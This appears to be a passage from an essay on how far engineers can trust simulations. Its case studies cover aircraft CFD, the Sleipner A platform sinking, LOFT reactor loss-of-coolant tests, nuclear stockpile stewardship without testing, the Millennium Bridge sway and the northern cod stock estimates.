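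Where computer models work, they have replaced a lot of testing. Boeing (2003) reported that its engineers had tested more than 50 wing configurations in wind tunnels for the 767, and expected to test no more than a dozen for the 7E7, which became the 787. Boeing (2004) gave similar figures of as many as 60 wings in the past and fewer than a dozen for the 7E7. The 7E7 figures were the manufacturer's forecasts during development, not final counts, but a drop of about three-quarters is too large to dismiss. The drop doesn't show how many months Boeing saved, because a tunnel model took nearly four months to build but a company can build several at once. Boeing also planned separate tunnel tests for noise, icing and flutter, and used pressures measured on the tunnel models to calibrate its calculations.

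*CFD Vision 2030 Study*, prepared for NASA (Slotnick, Khodadoust and colleagues, 2014), concluded that reliable use of flow calculation was still "confined to a small but important region of the operating design space" because the methods could not reliably predict turbulent separated flow. The CFD 2030 Integration Committee (2021) named only two calibrated regions: high-speed cruise, and low-speed flight at ordinary angles with moderate flap settings. Spalart and Strelets (2019) considered cruise "under rather good control" and listed stall, high lift, helicopters and landing gear among the hard cases.

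The hard cases matter most for safety, because separated flow often sets the limits within which an aircraft can fly, as Rizzi and Henningson (2022), in *Aeronautical CFD and Turbulence*, point out. One such limit is the stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wings can hold the aircraft up:

$$v_{\text{stall}} = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho S C_{L,\max}}}$$

Here $W$ is the aircraft's weight, $\rho$ the density of the air, $S$ the wing area and $C_{L,\max}$ the highest lift coefficient the wing can reach before it stalls. If the true coefficient is 10% below the calculated one, an aircraft calculated to stall at 200 km/h stalls at 211 km/h. A pilot who trusted the calculation could lose lift at a speed that seemed safe.

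Calculation is improving here too. Aerospace America reports that at a workshop in January 2022 several organisations accurately predicted the maximum lift of a complex aircraft model with its flaps and slats out. They computed the larger eddies directly, with up to two billion unknowns, and compared the results with tests in a British wind tunnel. To match the measurements well, they had to include the details of the tunnel itself. Another workshop that month still found serious disagreement when flow separated from a smooth surface, where no sharp edge fixes the point of separation. Designers can therefore trust calculation in more conditions than before, but they still need a wind tunnel to find out which ones.

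### The right equations, solved wrongly

Even when equations are easy to solve, an unchecked solution can also lead to disaster. The Sleipner A gas platform was to stand in the North Sea on a base of 24 concrete cells, with four shafts to support the deck. In August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger before fitting the deck when a wall failed. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991), the structure had cost 1.3 billion kroner ($194 million) and sank within minutes in 230 metres of water. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, put the total economic loss at about $700 million.

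The wall was part of a "tricell", a triangular space between neighbouring cells that filled with seawater as the base went down. The designers had calculated the stresses with NASTRAN, a widely used program, from the equations of linear elasticity, which describe how a stiff material deforms under load and had been known for more than a century. But their model was too coarse around the tricells. SINTEF found that it underestimated the shear stress, which tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next, by 47%, so the real stress was about 1.9 times the calculated one.

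According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the low figure led the designers to leave out the stirrups, steel loops that tie a wall together through its thickness. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the loss to both the inaccurate calculation and poor detailing of the reinforcement. If the steel bars had been about half a metre longer, or the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, the tricell could have withstood about another 20 metres of water.

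The designers could have caught the first error without testing any concrete. They could have repeated the calculation with smaller elements to see whether the stress changed, just as shorter time steps exposed the numerical error for the falling ball. They could also have checked the force in the tricell by hand. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise based on the accident, notes that engineers can often predict from experience where the critical sections will be. At a depth of 60 metres, seawater presses on each square metre of wall with a force of about 600 kilonewtons. A strip one metre high spanning four metres therefore bears 2,400 kilonewtons, and each end must carry about 1,200. A computer result of 640 must be wrong because it is 47% less than the force needed to balance the load.

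After the sinking, Norwegian Contractors commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). A few such tests before construction would probably have exposed the weak wall for a tiny fraction of the $700 million loss.

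## Test the code against experiments, as in reactor cooling

Reactor engineers could not break the main pipe of a power station to see whether the fuel would survive, so they calculated the answer. To find out how far to trust the calculation, they built a small reactor in Idaho where they could simulate a pipe break by opening valves. Fell and Modro (1990) explain in *An Account of the OECD LOFT Project* that full-scale tests would have taken too long, cost too much and damaged the plant, and could not have covered the many different plant designs. So engineers tested single components at nearly full size, combined the results into a computer code for the whole plant, and checked that code against accidents staged in a smaller but complete system. This check is useful only if the small system shows the same physical effects as the plant, with about the same influence on the outcome.

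### A broken pipe and the temperature of the fuel rods

A pressurised water reactor keeps its cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so the water stays liquid at over 300°C. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, and much of the water flashes into steam and escapes. This is called a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at about 6% of full power in the first seconds and about 1% an hour later. In a reactor that normally produces 3,400 megawatts of heat, 6% is about 200 megawatts. The emergency core cooling system has to replace the lost water before the fuel overheats.

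The safety quantity is the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature anywhere on the metal tubes that hold the fuel. The tubes are made of a zirconium alloy, which reacts with steam at high temperatures. The reaction produces hydrogen and more heat, and leaves the metal brittle. US rules limit the peak temperature to 2,200°F (1,478 K).

The conservation of energy gives a simple equation for one metre of fuel rod, if we treat the rod as having a single temperature $T$:

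$$C\frac{dT}{dt} = q - hP(T - T_c)$$

Here $C$ is the heat needed to warm that metre by one degree, $q$ is the heat it produces each second, $P$ is the rod's circumference and $T_c$ is the temperature of the water or steam around it. The heat-transfer coefficient, $h$, measures how well the surface passes heat to the coolant. It is fitted to data, and most of the difficulty of modelling the accident is in getting it right.

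For example, a rod 10.7 mm thick might be producing 2 kilowatts per metre after shutdown. If its surface is wet, $h$ might be 20,000 watts per square metre per degree, and the rod settles only 3 degrees above the water's temperature. If steam covers the surface, $h$ might be 200, and the rod settles 300 degrees above the steam's temperature. If $h$ is 100, it settles 600 degrees above. An engineer with a correct energy equation could therefore get the rod's temperature wrong by hundreds of degrees by misjudging either $h$ in steam or when the surface dries out and gets wet again.

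### The cooling hearings and Appendix K

In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor. Most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency that then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued interim rules in 1971. Critics challenged them at public hearings that ran from January 1972 into 1973. Some of the agency's own safety specialists testified that they did not trust the computer codes behind the rules.

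They had good reason, because even several years later the available codes were too simple to model the complex effects that theorists expected, and few facilities existed to test them (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989, *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*).

The agency kept licensing reactors without waiting for the science to improve, but it lowered the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and wrote Appendix K, a list of features that every licensing calculation had to include. Engineers had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its permitted power when the pipe broke, and that the fuel afterwards gave off 20% more heat than the standard curve predicted. They could not count emergency water injected while escaping steam might still carry it away. Once a rod's surface had dried out, they had to treat it as dry until the first, violent loss of water was over, even if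 their code calculated that water would return.

Researchers then kept two versions of their codes. The "evaluation model" version had the pessimistic assumptions built in and was used for licensing, while the "best estimate" version was meant to describe what would really happen. Both names appear in *Light Water Reactor Safety Research in the United States*, an overview by Bennett, Tong and Murley of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975.

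### Breaking the pipe at LOFT

The Idaho reactor was called LOFT, for Loss-of-Fluid Test. It produced 50 megawatts of heat, roughly one-seventieth as much as a large power station, from 1,300 fuel rods in a core 1.68 metres tall. In May 1967, the project's purpose changed to testing emergency cooling. Its engineers began with tests without nuclear heat, then tested a pipe break with the core at about two-thirds of the intended power density. On 12 May 1979, they ran test L2-3, which simulated a complete break of a main inlet pipe at conditions typical of a commercial plant.

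Several teams had calculated the result beforehand. Reeder (1979), in *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3*, compares their predictions with the measured peak of 914 K:

| Calculation | Error in the peak | Predicted peak |
|---|---|---|
| TRAC with an added formula for when dry surfaces get wet again | about 5 K too low | 909 K |
| TRAC | about 50 K too high | 964 K |
| Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer | about 95 K too high | 1,009 K |
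| RELAP4 | about 100 K too high | 1,014 K |
| RETRAN | about 120 K too high | 1,034 K |
| WREM, a licensing-style calculation | about 575 K too high | 1,489 K |

The hottest rods dried out about one second after the break and reached their peak temperature at five seconds. By eight seconds, water had wetted the whole core again, although the first emergency pump did not start until 14 seconds. This water came from the reactor's own cooling system. Once hotter water reached the break and began to boil there, less could escape than the main pumps were still delivering, so the surplus flowed down into the vessel and up through the core. The rods later dried out a second time, and the emergency water had cooled them all by 54 seconds. Reeder found no sign of damaged fuel.

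The codes calculated the pressures and flows quite well. Their errors were in the cladding temperature. Only the version of TRAC with the added formula predicted the early wetting, with an error of just 5 K. But the previous LOFT test had shown the same effect some months earlier, so the modellers may have known what to look for.

The measurement also needed checking. The thermocouples (electrical thermometers) sat on the outside of the rods, where they could act as cooling fins, and researchers suspected that they had caused the early cooling. According to Modro and colleagues, tests in other facilities showed that the cooling was real but that the thermocouples delayed the drying and so lowered the measured peak. Researchers still had not settled the size of the correction in 1989. The true peak was probably somewhat above 914 K, which would mean that the ordinary TRAC prediction was more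 accurate than it looks and the apparently excellent one less accurate.

Later LOFT tests confirmed the explanation for the early wetting. When engineers cut the power to the main pumps and disconnected their flywheels, so that the pumps slowed down quickly, the core stayed dry. LOFT ran 44 experiments over nine years, and ten countries paid for the later ones. In the last, in July 1985, the engineers deliberately let the fuel become severely damaged. These tests, not the speed of the computers, determined how long the work took. Modro and colleagues found that even the newer codes of the late 1980s calculated the flows well but the early cooling badly, so running the codes more often could not have shown how large that cooling was.

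It was still unclear whether emergency water that reached the core in a small reactor would also reach it in a large one. A later full-size test of how much of this water escapes through the break showed a larger safety margin than the small tests had suggested.

### Why an error of 575 K was tolerable

The WREM result was a terrible prediction. The rod that got hottest started at about 596 K and warmed by 318 degrees, but WREM predicted a rise of 893 degrees. The calculated peak was slightly above the legal limit, and the real peak was 564 degrees below it. Appendix K probably explains much of the gap, because it did not let engineers count on the early wetting that ended the real temperature rise after five seconds.

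For a licensing decision, though, the direction of the error mattered more than its size. If a plant met the limit under these assumptions, regulators had good reason to think it would also meet it in a real accident, even though they could not say by how much. This safety margin let them license reactors in 1974, five years before LOFT tested a pipe break at full power density.

This works only if people know which direction is cautious, and they can get that wrong even in a rule written to be pessimistic. Appendix K listed a formula by Dougall and Rohsenow as acceptable for calculating heat transfer. Later research showed that the formula overestimated cooling under some conditions, which made the calculated rod temperature too low. The Federal Register notice *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988) removed the formula from the list but let plants with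 approved calculations keep using it, as long as they made no change that lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could defend this because it had compared the licensing calculations with realistic ones and found that the licensing calculations were still very pessimistic overall. Before that research, it had only the judgement that the cautious assumptions outweighed any mistakes among them.

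Margins also limited the power of some reactors and could make other risks worse. Neutrons from the core gradually make the steel of the reactor vessel brittle. Operators can protect the vessel by moving power away from its wall, but this makes other parts of the core run hotter, and the pessimistic cooling calculation limited how much power they could move. When a member of the public objected that there was nothing wrong with large margins, the Commission replied that unnecessary ones use up resources that could improve safety elsewhere.

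### The 1988 rule and the value of smaller errors

The 1988 rule let companies replace the pessimistic assumptions with a realistic calculation, provided that they compared it with experiments, estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limit. The Commission accepted the 95th percentile as high enough. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the requirement for temperature is

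$$T_{\text{best}} + 1.645\,\sigma < 1478 \text{ K}$$

Suppose the best estimate for a plant is 1,200 K. With a standard deviation of 200 K, the 95th percentile is 1,529 K and the plant fails the safety test. If experiments cut the standard deviation to 100 K, the 95th percentile falls to 1,365 K and the plant passes. Reducing the uncertainty adds 164 K of usable margin without any change to the reactor or its cooling system.

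That margin was worth a lot of money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that a plant able to raise its power by 5% would save replacement energy costs with a present value of $18 million to $127 million over its remaining life. Thirty such plants would save at least $540 million. The Commission's *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*, which summarises the extensive research behind the rule, has 736 references.

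The rule also covered errors that cancel out. A company had to report within 30 days if the temperature effects of changes and corrections to its calculation added up to more than 50°F, with increases and decreases both counted as positive. If one correction raised the calculated peak by 40°F and another lowered it by 40°F, the total was 80°F, and the company had to report it even though the calculated peak had not changed. This seems right, because two large mistakes are a reason to distrust a code even when its final result looks fine.

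The weak point is the uncertainty estimate. The Commission admitted that nobody could derive the probability with full mathematical rigour. Outside reviewers generally liked the method it had developed for its own codes, but nobody had yet applied it to small leaks or to the refilling of the core, and some reviewers doubted that it would work there. Such an estimate also covers only the effects that somebody has thought to include. Before LOFT, a careful engineer could have varied every number in a code without ever producing the early wetting of the core. That effect made the accident milder, but the method could not guarantee that an omitted effect would do so.

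### Three Mile Island and the small leak

On 28 March 1979, six weeks before test L2-3, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The leak was far smaller than the pipe break that LOFT was about to simulate, and the emergency pumps started as designed. But steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed up the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, and the operators wrongly concluded that there was too much water. They cut the flow from the emergency pumps, so the core boiled dry and about half of it melted.

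The operators were also being cautious. Their training had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the steam at the top cushions the system against surges in pressure. The engineers who wrote Appendix K knew that assuming less cooling water was pessimistic, but the operators had to weigh the danger of too little water against the danger of a full pressuriser, and they mistakenly guarded against a full pressuriser.

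Research had prepared the industry for a different accident from the one at Three Mile Island. Bennett and colleagues, writing before it happened, describe the loss-of-coolant accident as one of about 47 starting events analysed in safety reports, and say it received the most attention largely because of the hearings. Research on fire protection and on how people operate reactors was still relatively new. LOFT's designers had concentrated on the large break because they thought it would test the emergency cooling most severely. That was reasonable if the cooling system worked and everyone left it alone. A small leak drains the reactor slowly, so the pumps can keep up, but it also gives people time to intervene and make things worse.

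In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency flow. The reactor was at only 9% power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned in writing that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The missing step was to take the Davis-Besse event seriously and work through what would happen at full power.

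Engineers could not realistically have learned about the large break by waiting for one to happen. If a reactor has one such break per 100,000 years of operation, on average, 400 reactors would have one every 250 years. Codes and experiments taught engineers a great deal about these breaks in less than two decades. Simulation therefore greatly sped up learning, but only about an accident that engineers had already identified.

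Even after small leaks had been identified as a concern, the codes did not model them reliably. On 20 November 1979, less than eight months after Three Mile Island, LOFT ran test L3-1, with a hole about 16 mm across. Eleven groups in Europe, Japan and the United States simulated the test with seven codes, and Peterson, Polk and Sellars (1981) compared the results with the measurements in *International Standard Problem 9 (LOFT Test L3-1) Preliminary Comparison Report*. Most groups got the pressure right for the first five minutes but did much worse on the flow out of the hole. The measured flow began at about 18 kg a second, while the calculated flows began at 12 to 23 kg a second and then mostly followed the wrong trend. An error of 5 kg a second adds up to 1.5 tonnes of water in five minutes, and in a small leak the amount of water left determines whether the core stays covered.

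In the test, the core stayed covered and the cladding never overheated. Four calculations predicted that it would heat up, and in one of them a hot rod reached 1,054 K. Two others stopped while the temperature was still climbing fast. The choice of code does not explain the disagreement, because a Swiss institute, a French laboratory and a British company all used RELAP4/MOD6, and only the Swiss institute predicted overheating. The groups divided the reactor into different numbers of blocks, from 18 to 31, and modeled the separation of steam and water differently. They also multiplied the calculated flow through the hole by different factors, between 0.86 and 1. These choices are fitted parts of the simulation as much as any formula inside the program, so validating a code for one group does not automatically validate it for another.

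After Three Mile Island, the Commission told the industry to make its small-leak calculations more realistic. When it relaxed the rules for large breaks in 1988, it considered such breaks so unlikely that using realistic instead of pessimistic calculations would have little effect on the risk to the public.

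## Decide what old tests still support, as in nuclear weapons since 1992

The scientists who look after American nuclear weapons have had no new full-scale test to check their codes against since 23 September 1992, whereas reactor engineers could check theirs against new accidents staged at LOFT. According to the National Academies, the directors of the three weapons laboratories must still state in writing every year whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume. For these judgments, they rely on simulation, smaller experiments, and the records of about a thousand past explosions.

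### How simulation replaced testing

At the height of the Cold War, the United States exploded about one warhead a week in the Nevada desert. Congress passed a nine-month moratorium on testing in 1992, and President Clinton extended it the following year. The plan for managing without tests became known as stockpile stewardship, and it used simulation to maintain confidence in the existing weapons without any explosions. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) is a history of the plan by Victor Reis, who led the team that drew it up, and two officials. The team expected to spend $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as testing had cost.

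In 1993 the planners decided that they needed computers 10,000 times faster than the best of the day. They thought they had about ten years to get them, because the weapons were ageing and the last experts with test experience would soon retire. That meant doubling the speed every nine months. At the usual pace, a doubling every 18 months, computers would have become only about 100 times faster in ten years. The computing initiative began in the mid-1990s and reached its target of 100 trillion calculations a second in 2005, according to the Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments*. Most of the effort went into software, and hardware took less than a sixth of the budget (Peery 2003, *Big engineering in the field of scientific computing*).

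### From adjustable knobs to physical models

The old codes contained "knobs", numbers with no physical meaning that programmers adjusted until the codes reproduced past test results. Peery, who worked on the new codes at Los Alamos, writes that the heavy test schedule left little time for anything better. Like the falling ball's drag coefficient, these numbers worked within the tested range, but nobody knew how well they would work beyond it. This was tolerable while testing continued, because the next explosion would expose a bad prediction.

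Weapons become less like the ones that were tested, even if nobody redesigns them. Their materials age, and engineers often can't make replacement parts the way their predecessors did, because the old methods have been lost or break modern safety and environmental rules. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons programme, called extrapolation with the old codes "certainly perilous" in its ten-year strategy (NNSA, 2004). It wanted to replace the codes' tuned parameters with models of the underlying physics, which should still hold when a weapon no longer matches the one tested decades ago.

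The laboratories only partly succeeded. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a 2008 review of their methods by outside experts, found that the codes still had four knobs, or adjustable parameters, which together represented the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. Even the most advanced computers also lacked the memory and speed to run the best physical models at a fine enough resolution for the results to stabilize. When such a simulation disagrees with an old test, scientists may mistake a numerical error for a flaw in the physics, or the reverse.

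### What the codes rest on

Weapons modellers check their simulations mainly against the archive of past tests. According to the Department of Energy, they now simulate whole groups of experiments with one fixed set of choices, so that they can't tune the code separately to each. This is a real improvement, but it is a weaker check than Euro NCAP's rule that carmakers submit their predictions before the crash test, because the weapons scientists already know how every old test came out. Nobody has compared a prediction for a whole weapon with a new explosion since 1992.

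The archive also needs work before anyone can use it. The National Academy of Sciences (2009) reviewed it in a letter to the programme's managers. The records are largely oscilloscope traces, film, chemical samples and written notes. For a fair comparison, scientists calculate what the old instrument should have shown, including the effects of its cables, and set that beside the trace it recorded. In doing so, they found errors in the reported data, earlier analyses and the computer models. The two laboratories that design warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore, also got systematically different answers when they calculated the size of explosions from chemical measurements.

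Some designers' notebooks were missing, and some data sat in individual scientists' safes. The gaps were worst for the early tests, which were more likely to include failures and surprises, the results that best show where a code goes wrong. The laboratories still have a thousand full-scale results to argue over, while AI developers have no archive of AI catastrophes.

Other experiments supply some of the data missing from the archive. Scientists take X-ray images of full-scale tests that use substitute materials, and they test real plutonium in quantities too small to cause a nuclear explosion. Engineers also inspect weapons from the stockpile and investigate any unexpected change.

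Research on plutonium ageing combined these sources. When stewardship began, people had been making plutonium for barely 50 years, so nobody had seen how it aged beyond that. Many experts expected helium from radioactive decay to collect into voids and weaken the metal fairly quickly. Researchers studied samples from the stockpile, modelled the damage by computer, and sped up ageing in other samples by mixing in a form of plutonium that decays faster. They found helium bubbles but no swelling from voids, and in 2006 the laboratories estimated that the plutonium cores of most weapon types would last at least 85 years.

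This is one of the clearest cases of scientists learning about ageing faster than the material aged. Much of the speed came from physically accelerating the decay, with naturally aged samples as a check. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that in 2016 scientists still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves under the violent conditions of actual use.

### Margins, uncertainties and errors nobody has thought of

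Since 2001, the laboratories have summarised their confidence with a ratio. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2006 that NNSA had made this its principal method for certifying weapons without tests. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{V - T}{U_V + U_T}$$

Here $V$ is the best estimate of how well some stage of the weapon performs in poor conditions, and $T$ is the best estimate of the minimum it needs. The margin, $M$, is the gap between them. $U_V$ is how far the true performance might be below $V$, $U_T$ is how far the true minimum might be above $T$, and their sum is the uncertainty, $U$.

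With invented numbers, suppose that $V$ is 130 and $T$ is 100, so the margin is 30. If $U_V$ is 6 and $U_T$ is 4, the uncertainty is 10 and the ratio is 3, which looks comfortable. Now suppose that the code leaves out a physical effect, and that accounting for it would raise the uncertainty to 30. The true ratio is then 1, so the margin is no larger than the possible error. The scientists don't know about the missing effect, so they keep reporting a ratio of 3.

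Like the uncertainty estimates for reactor codes, $U$ covers only the errors that somebody has thought of. The National Academies found that the laboratories had put much of their effort into varying their codes' inputs, which can't reveal missing physics. Comparing the codes with experiments can reveal it, but the committee saw no clear way to tell whether the codes' error on past experiments would apply to a new case.

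In 2008, the laboratories had not agreed on whether $U$ meant one standard deviation or two. For a bell curve, a ratio of 1 means a 16% chance that the weapon falls short if $U$ is one standard deviation, and about 2% if it is two. The laboratories wanted ratios well above 1, but how far above they should be depends on the definition.

The committee also gave an example of how a single probability can mislead. Suppose varied manufacturing makes 10% of weapons fail. Using two weapons instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 90% to 99%. Now suppose all the weapons are alike and scientists are 90% sure the design works. A second weapon adds nothing, because it will fail if the first does. An error in the code used to certify a design would likewise affect every weapon of that design.

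### A safety belief that better computing corrected

Scientists had used better computers to find an error of this sort shortly before testing ended. In December 1990, a panel of three physicists reported to the House Armed Services Committee on the safety of American warheads, and part of their report appears in Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), *Nuclear Warhead Safety*. Supercomputers had become more than 100 times faster since the 1970s, and in the previous three years scientists had used them to calculate in three dimensions how an accident might set off a nuclear explosion.

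The new calculations showed that the earlier two-dimensional ones had been inadequate and in some cases misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than people had believed. The panel put the specifics in a classified section, so outsiders can't tell how much greater the risk was.

A two-dimensional model has to assume some kind of symmetry, which a plane crash may not have. Programmers could have refined the old calculation indefinitely without learning this, just as smaller time steps could not reveal the falling ball's drag crisis.

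Experience would not have revealed the danger either. Drell and colleagues wrote that nobody can physically confirm, for every possible accident, that the risk is as low as one in a million. Showing this by trial alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million staged accidents without a failure, and the United States conducted only about a thousand nuclear tests of all kinds. This is a strong case for simulation, which revealed a danger that decades without an accidental nuclear explosion had not.

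By then, the government had already taken one type of missile off its alert bombers and begun modifying some artillery shells. The new calculations were only part of the reason, since people had been warning about the missile since 1974. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, most of the panel's concerns had been resolved by 1995, largely because the military retired the weapons. Retiring a weapon is a good response to a worrying simulation because it removes the risk even if the simulation overestimated it.

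### How far a design may drift

In October 1999, Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch wrote to the Senate, which was considering a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. They said nobody had made the scientific case that the weapons could be kept reliable in the long term without testing. The Senate did not approve the treaty. Reis and colleagues concede that such doubts were arguably justified at the time, but think the laboratories have since answered them. The secretaries of defence and energy have certified the weapons after every annual assessment, and a congressional panel concluded in 2014 that stewardship had so far sustained confidence in them.

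These certificates are weaker evidence than they sound, because they record what well-informed people believed, and no explosion has shown whether those people were right. The programme's defenders have better evidence from parts of weapons that engineers can still test. For example, while the F-35 fighter was still in development, engineers simulated the conditions that a refurbished bomb would meet inside it. According to the Department of Energy, later flight tests showed that the simulations were accurate. The simulations were real predictions, but they covered conditions such as vibration, not a nuclear explosion.

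The laboratories' fusion research gives reason for caution about simulating the nuclear part. When they planned the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, their best codes indicated that it could ignite a small capsule of fusion fuel, but by 2016 it had not done so. Flaws in the capsule and unevenness in the laser's push mattered far more than scientists had expected, and even a supporting plastic film 110 nanometres thick could disturb the result. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, after some thirteen years of experiments. Defenders can fairly reply that nobody had ever ignited such a capsule in a laboratory, whereas every weapon in the stockpile descends from tested designs, but this defence holds only for weapons that stay close to those designs.

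Independent reviewers set roughly the same limit on what old tests could support. In 2005, Congress asked for studies of a new, more dependable warhead and wanted to know whether the laboratories could certify one without testing. The National Research Council answered in 2008 that they could in principle, if the design was "sufficiently 'close'" to tested ones, and told the laboratories to look for ways to measure closeness. The committee had found that judging closeness relied heavily on experts. A designer who was 30 at the last test is now 64, so fewer and fewer of those experts have seen a test contradict one of their predictions. Congress never authorised the new warhead's development.

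The pressure to move further from tested designs has grown since. In the Department of Energy's history of the computing programme, the programme's director writes that it will have to help develop weapons that "could be very different from those in the current stockpile". NNSA also plans new factories for plutonium cores, at an expected cost of more than $30 billion.

In August 2026, NNSA released the full summary of a study of plutonium ageing by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. According to *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026), JASON found that the existing cores are beginning to age but remain adequate, and still recommended going ahead with producing new ones. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argues that NNSA is cutting corners on safety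 to fix a problem that JASON did not find. *Nuclear Watchdog Sues for Plutonium Pit Production "Special Study"* (Coghlan, 2026) adds that all the planned cores are for new designs, which nobody can test under the moratorium, so they could lower confidence in the weapons or give the government a reason to resume testing.

Both critics campaign against the factories, and JASON's recommendation counts against their conclusion. There can be reasons to build a factory before the old cores wear out. But Coghlan seems right about confidence. A new design can differ much more from the tested weapons than an ageing weapon does, since ageing causes small, slow changes that scientists can measure by taking samples.

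The moratorium came into question in late October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) discuss the confusion that followed, since the Department of Energy tests warheads and officials did not make clear whether the president meant explosions. In *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025), experts say that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, and could catch up on what Americans had learned from theirs. Coghlan still described the moratorium as in force in August 2026. On 30 September, NNSA (2026) announced an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to help detect small nuclear tests.

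## Judge simulators that have no underlying law

Weapons scientists base their codes on well-established physics, even where they have had to adjust it. Nobody has comparable equations for how a crowd walks, how many cod will die over a winter, or how one person's body will respond to a meal. People simulate all three anyway, and some of these simulations work. So knowing the equations is not necessary for a good simulator, and the falling ball example showed that it is not sufficient either.

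### The Millennium Bridge and its walkers

The Millennium Bridge, a footbridge in London, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed too much from side to side under the crowd. Its engineers could calculate how a suspension bridge of a given mass and stiffness vibrates, but they had not modelled how people react when the deck starts to move.

*Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains why the sideways force from walkers seemed safe to ignore. A walker pushes sideways only about a tenth as hard as they push down, and designers assumed that the left and right pushes would cancel out in a crowd with unrelated steps.

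Arup, the firm that had engineered the bridge, then studied people walking on it. In one test the sway stayed small until about 160 people were on the north span, and then grew quickly. Arup found that each walker, on average, pushed slightly in the direction in which the bridge was already moving. Ordinary damping drains energy from a vibration, and the walkers were doing the opposite. Belykh and colleagues write the bridge's total damping as

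$$c_T = c_0 + N\bar{\sigma}, \qquad N_{\text{crit}} = -\frac{c_0}{\bar{\sigma}}$$

where $c_0$ is the damping of the empty bridge, $N$ is the number of walkers and $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average contribution of each, which is usually negative. With invented numbers, if $c_0$ is 30,000 and each walker contributes −200, the damping reaches zero at 150 people. With 149 the sway dies away, and with 151 it grows exponentially.

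An engineer who tested this imaginary bridge with 100 people and measured only how far it moved would see nothing alarming. If the engineer also measured the damping, it would be 20,000 with 50 people and 10,000 with 100, a line that reaches zero at 150. Whether a test below the threshold gives any warning therefore depends on which safety quantity is measured. Real bridges also have such thresholds. On the Pedro and Inês footbridge in Portugal, 73 people produced a peak sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², and 145 people produced 1.2 m/s².

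Belykh and colleagues argue that any falling into step among the walkers was a result of the sway, not its cause, as the popular explanation had held for years. In their account, a bridge that shifts under a planted foot changes the angle of the leg, and so the sideways force, in a way that adds energy on average even if nobody's steps match. This effect, called negative damping, triggered the sway in all three models of walkers they simulated. The most thorough study of a swaying bridge estimated that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with it, and Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge swayed in two ways at once, neither of them matched to the average walking pace. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still gives the older explanation, which does not easily explain the Clifton measurements.

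Arup fitted extra dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002 and stopped swaying. A measured effect per walker was enough to fix the bridge, even though the cause of that effect was still disputed two decades later. This counts against the idea that a simulation needs a known law.

Someone could also have measured the effect earlier. Belykh and colleagues list about 30 bridges that crowds have made sway, including a German footbridge reported in 1972 and a Japanese one reported in 1993. Designers still paid little attention to sideways vibration before 2000. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, reports of the earlier cases had not reached the people who needed them.

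### Counting northern cod

The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. Canada closed it in July 1992, after years in which government scientists had overestimated how many fish were left. Their calculations rested on an equation that nobody could dispute:

$$N_{t+1} = N_t - C_t - D_t + R_t$$

The number of fish next year is the number this year, minus those caught ($C$), minus those that die naturally ($D$), plus the young fish that join the stock ($R$). This is bookkeeping, so it is exactly true. But only the catch is recorded, and even that record can be incomplete.

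Scientists can work backwards to estimate how many fish were born in a year long past. They add up how many of them the boats eventually caught and allow for natural deaths, which they usually took to be about 18% a year. The method gives a decent estimate of the stock ten years ago. But the catch limit depends on the present stock, where the method is weakest because most of those fish have not been caught yet.

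For recent years, the scientists relied on research surveys and on commercial trawlers' hourly cod catch. Trawler crews go where the fish are instead of sampling the sea at random, and they get better at finding them. Suppose the catch rate is proportional to the square root of the stock instead of the stock itself. When the stock falls to a quarter, the catch rate only halves, so the scientists think half the fish remain. A catch limit meant to take 20% of the stock then takes 40%, and the stock falls faster while the trawlers still report decent catches.

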